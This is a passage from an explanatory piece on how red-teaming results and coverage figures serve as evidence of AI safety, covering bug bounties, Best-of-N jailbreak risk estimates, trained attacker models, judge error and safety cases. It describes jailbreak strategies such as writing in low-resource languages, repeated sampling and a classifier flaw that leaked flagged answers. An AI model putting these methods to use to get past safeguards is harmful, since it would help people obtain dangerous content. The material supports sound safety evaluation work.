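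## Coverage figures as evidence of safety

A developer might use a coverage figure to argue that ordinary users will rarely meet a failure, or that an attacker will not find one. The same test results can be good evidence about users and poor evidence about attackers, because users send whatever messages they need to, while attackers choose the ones most likely to work. Suppose the assistant's failure rate on prompts about weapons depends on their language:

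| Language | Share of users' messages | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.1% |
| Chinese | 6% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 3% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | 1% | 20% |

The assistant fails on 0.32% of these messages. An attacker who writes in Swahili succeeds on 20% of attempts and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

To support the claim about users, the team needs tests drawn from real use or reweighted to match it. The bound from a random sample, such as 0.15% after 2,000 messages without a failure, applies to this claim but not to the claim about attackers.

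### The chosen worst case

Yoav Hollander proposes applying the coverage maps used for self-driving cars to AI models. He considers such maps excellent for preventing accidents but less useful for security, because "rates stop being meaningful when an adversary deterministically exploits the worst case". He makes the same distinction for AI models. Defending against a model that already has harmful goals resembles security, because the model may cheat on its tests. Training a mostly well-behaved model to stay that way in unusual situations is more like preventing accidents.

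Hollander is right about an attacker who already has a prompt that works every time. An attacker without one has to search for it, which takes time and can fail. Suppose the assistant always fails when a prompt has six particular values and never otherwise. The red team's 2,000 random prompts would miss this failure 61% of the time. An attacker who also chose prompts at random would need about 12,300 of them for a 95% chance of success. That would take less than three and a half hours at one prompt per second, but much longer if the developer limits or bans accounts that send suspicious requests.

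An attacker would need only a few dozen attempts to find the Swahili weakness. A grid with 125 tests in each box would also reveal it, so the team could fix it first. Good coverage of small combinations can therefore remove the attacks that take the fewest attempts to find, though it can't rule out the rest. But real attackers don't search at random, and they may vary an attribute the team never listed. Once one of them publishes a working prompt, everyone else can use it without searching.

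### Red-team hours

Since attackers have to search, a red team can report how much effort it spent without success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports this effort for a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic offered outsiders money for ways around its safeguards. The safeguards were classifiers, separate models that check users' messages and the AI's answers and block harmful ones.

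Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in an area. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

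The researchers estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into blocks of equal length and counting the blocks in which each person used the system. They then calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reported hours may make this estimate too high.

If successes arrived at a constant rate, 4,720 hours without one would give a 95% upper bound of about one success per 1,600 hours. At the lower end of the interval, the bound would be one per 1,100 hours. But the total averages only 26 hours per active participant, so the result is weak evidence about someone who develops one idea for months, or about a group that shares its progress.

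The bound also depends on what counts as a success. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software flaw that let part of an answer through after a classifier had flagged it. The researchers excluded it because the classifiers had worked. But an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system failed. Counting this report would change the bound to about one success per 1,000 hours.

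The participants also spent those hours attacking one version of the system, a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product. A later version refused much less, but they had not attacked it directly.

The number of hours spent red-teaming doesn't show which parts of the input space testers searched, since an hour spent repeating a familiar idea counts as much as an hour spent on a new one. A team that reports hours should also report which input attributes, and which combinations of them, its testers tried.

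### Success under repeated attempts

Attempts are easier to count than hours. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how often an attack method will succeed if an attacker can keep trying. They measure the share of harmful requests on which at least one of *N* attempts works. (The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extended results to more prompts, whereas these extend them to more attempts on the same requests.)

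The simple approach of making 100 attempts on each request and treating the observed success rate as the true one can underestimate risk, because it counts any request with no successes as permanently safe. If a request's true success rate is one in 500, all 100 attempts will usually fail, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Their method, SABER, assumes instead that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, as in partial pooling. It estimates the distribution's parameters from the number of successes on each request. One of these parameters, *α*, determines how quickly the remaining requests give way:

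success after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the 30% that still fail by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. This leaves 12%, so the predicted success rate is 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests in 12 settings, which combined three attack methods, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors for the 12 settings average 1.66.) The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 settings, by as much as six points. A developer should allow for this, because a low prediction makes the system look safer than it is.

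The experiments also show that the ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the other method on 75.2%, according to one of the judges. A team that tried each request only once would have misjudged which method was the greater threat.

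Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three settings, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the last prediction is below the 200 attempts they had already made.

SABER's parameters describe one set of requests and one attack method. Even a Beta distribution that fits those requests perfectly provides no information about other kinds of requests. The method also treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

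### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Attackers that learn can become more successful and less varied at the same time, as the Stanford project on rewards for new boxes suggested. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this throughout training. One language model learned to attack another, which learned to resist, and Tava ran the process three times. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded.

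The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests after each of its 24 updates. Tava measured the attacks' spread as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. In a separate set of attacks at the end of training, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread. The share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

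In two runs, the attackers' spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value before it fell. Attacks also became longer during training, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers had kept 68% to 72% of their spread. Tava stopped training after seeing the measurements fall below a 75% target, so the final results may somewhat exaggerate the decline. Without a comparison group, the experiment can't show whether the reward, the changing defender or something else caused the decline.

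The three runs produced 110,592 attacks during training, but this total overstates how widely they searched. One family of attacks made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three, according to automatic labels. If a developer trains an assistant to resist such an attacker, the success rate may fall because the assistant has learned to recognise that family. Other people attacking the assistant may still try different methods. Reporting how many new cells each thousand attempts reaches would show this narrowing.

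### When two exercises are comparable

Developers also compare success rates to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when this is reasonable. Both rates have to measure the same quantity, the prompts have to represent the same population of attacks, and the judge has to measure success validly in both cases.

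In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the two rates measured different quantities. The older method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and used a program to pick the answer most likely to count as a success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will work, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

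Repetition alone can have a large effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best attack method in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, although that study used a different judge.

Those 160 prompts also illustrate the problem with populations. They were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one is just a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on such prompts may show that a model is helpful rather than unsafe.

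Even with the same prompts, a judge can make equally safe systems look different. If *p* is the true failure rate, *h* is the share of failures that the judge catches, and *e* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

expected measured rate = *hp* + *e*(1 − *p*)

In this example from the paper, the judge is equally accurate overall on both systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
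| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Failures the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe answers it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A team can estimate *h* and *e* for each system by having people label a sample of answers, then calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *e*) / (*h* − *e*), which gives 50% for both systems here. This works less well for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge flags 2% of safe answers, nearly all of the measured rate is false alarms, and a small error in the estimate of *e* could hide the real failures completely.

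Coverage figures need similar care because they depend on which attributes each team listed. These problems don't affect individual examples, though, since a confirmed failure is a real weakness however the team found it.

### The effect of instructions

Two exercises can use the same model and judge and still differ because their testers had different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. It identifies thirteen dimensions on which they vary:

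- **The request:** how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, and whether it contains examples or defines harm.
- **The testers and their task:** their expertise, the system they attack, the rules they follow, and their role in the process.
- **The organisation:** how the exercise judges success, what form reports take, how much time or how many queries testers have, whether they work at the same time, and what incentives they receive.

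The differences can be large. For example, time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then simulated exercises with an automated attacker. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three areas of risk at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. With 100 attacks per version on each of five models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results:

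| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / at an intermediate level / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the area of risk altered an attack's odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. The main patterns also appeared when a more advanced model wrote the attacks.

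The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers chose the area and level of detail for each version, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. Other differences between the originals may therefore explain the results.

The researchers conclude that coverage depends mostly on how an exercise is designed, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms testers weren't asked to look for. Their simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attacks revealed, so they support this conclusion only indirectly. The reasoning is still sound, because if nobody asks testers to look for privacy failures, a report that lists none is little evidence that the assistant protects privacy.

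### Coverage within a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set one out for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer follows four steps:

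1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given time.
3. A mathematical model converts this effort into expected harm.
4. The developer keeps testing after release, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

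The formula for expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the probability of success after an investment of time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards make the same progress take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use two a day, so the work takes 50 days. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per request, it takes 100 days. If 40% of novices would persist for 50 days but only 10% for 100, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by three-quarters.

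This approach also accounts for attacks that spread after someone discovers them. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak became available, so a developer that responds within a month would have enough time. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

The example's claim about coverage is that the set of requests "is representative of user requests" for help with the harm in question. Without this claim, the red team's results apply only to the requests in the set. The only evidence the example gives for the claim is "expert assessment".

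The premise concerns only what people ask for, because the testers may phrase each request however they like. In the running example, topic would help define the request, while an attacker could freely choose the language, tone and spelling. A developer therefore needs to cover harmful goals broadly and search extensively for ways of expressing them. A single coverage percentage over all ten attributes doesn't distinguish between the two.

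A developer could support the premise by classifying the requests by attributes such as the stage of a harmful project and the kind of help needed. It could then report which combinations of attributes the set includes and compare them with those in records of past misuse. Outsiders could check this more easily than an expert's overall judgement, although experts would still have to choose the attributes.

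The choice of requests can greatly affect the results. In Anthropic's bug bounty, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, but only four did for the hardest. A set of questions like the hardest one would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

When there are too many routes to harm to represent them all, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that attackers should find especially easy to get answered. If attackers fail on those, they will probably fail on the others too. The tested requests then don't have to be representative, but the developer needs evidence that untested requests are at least as well protected. It could list many more requests, pick 59 at random and test whether any is easier than the ones already tested. If none is, the developer can be 95% confident that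 fewer than about 5% of the listed requests are easier, though this bound does not cover routes to harm that nobody listed.
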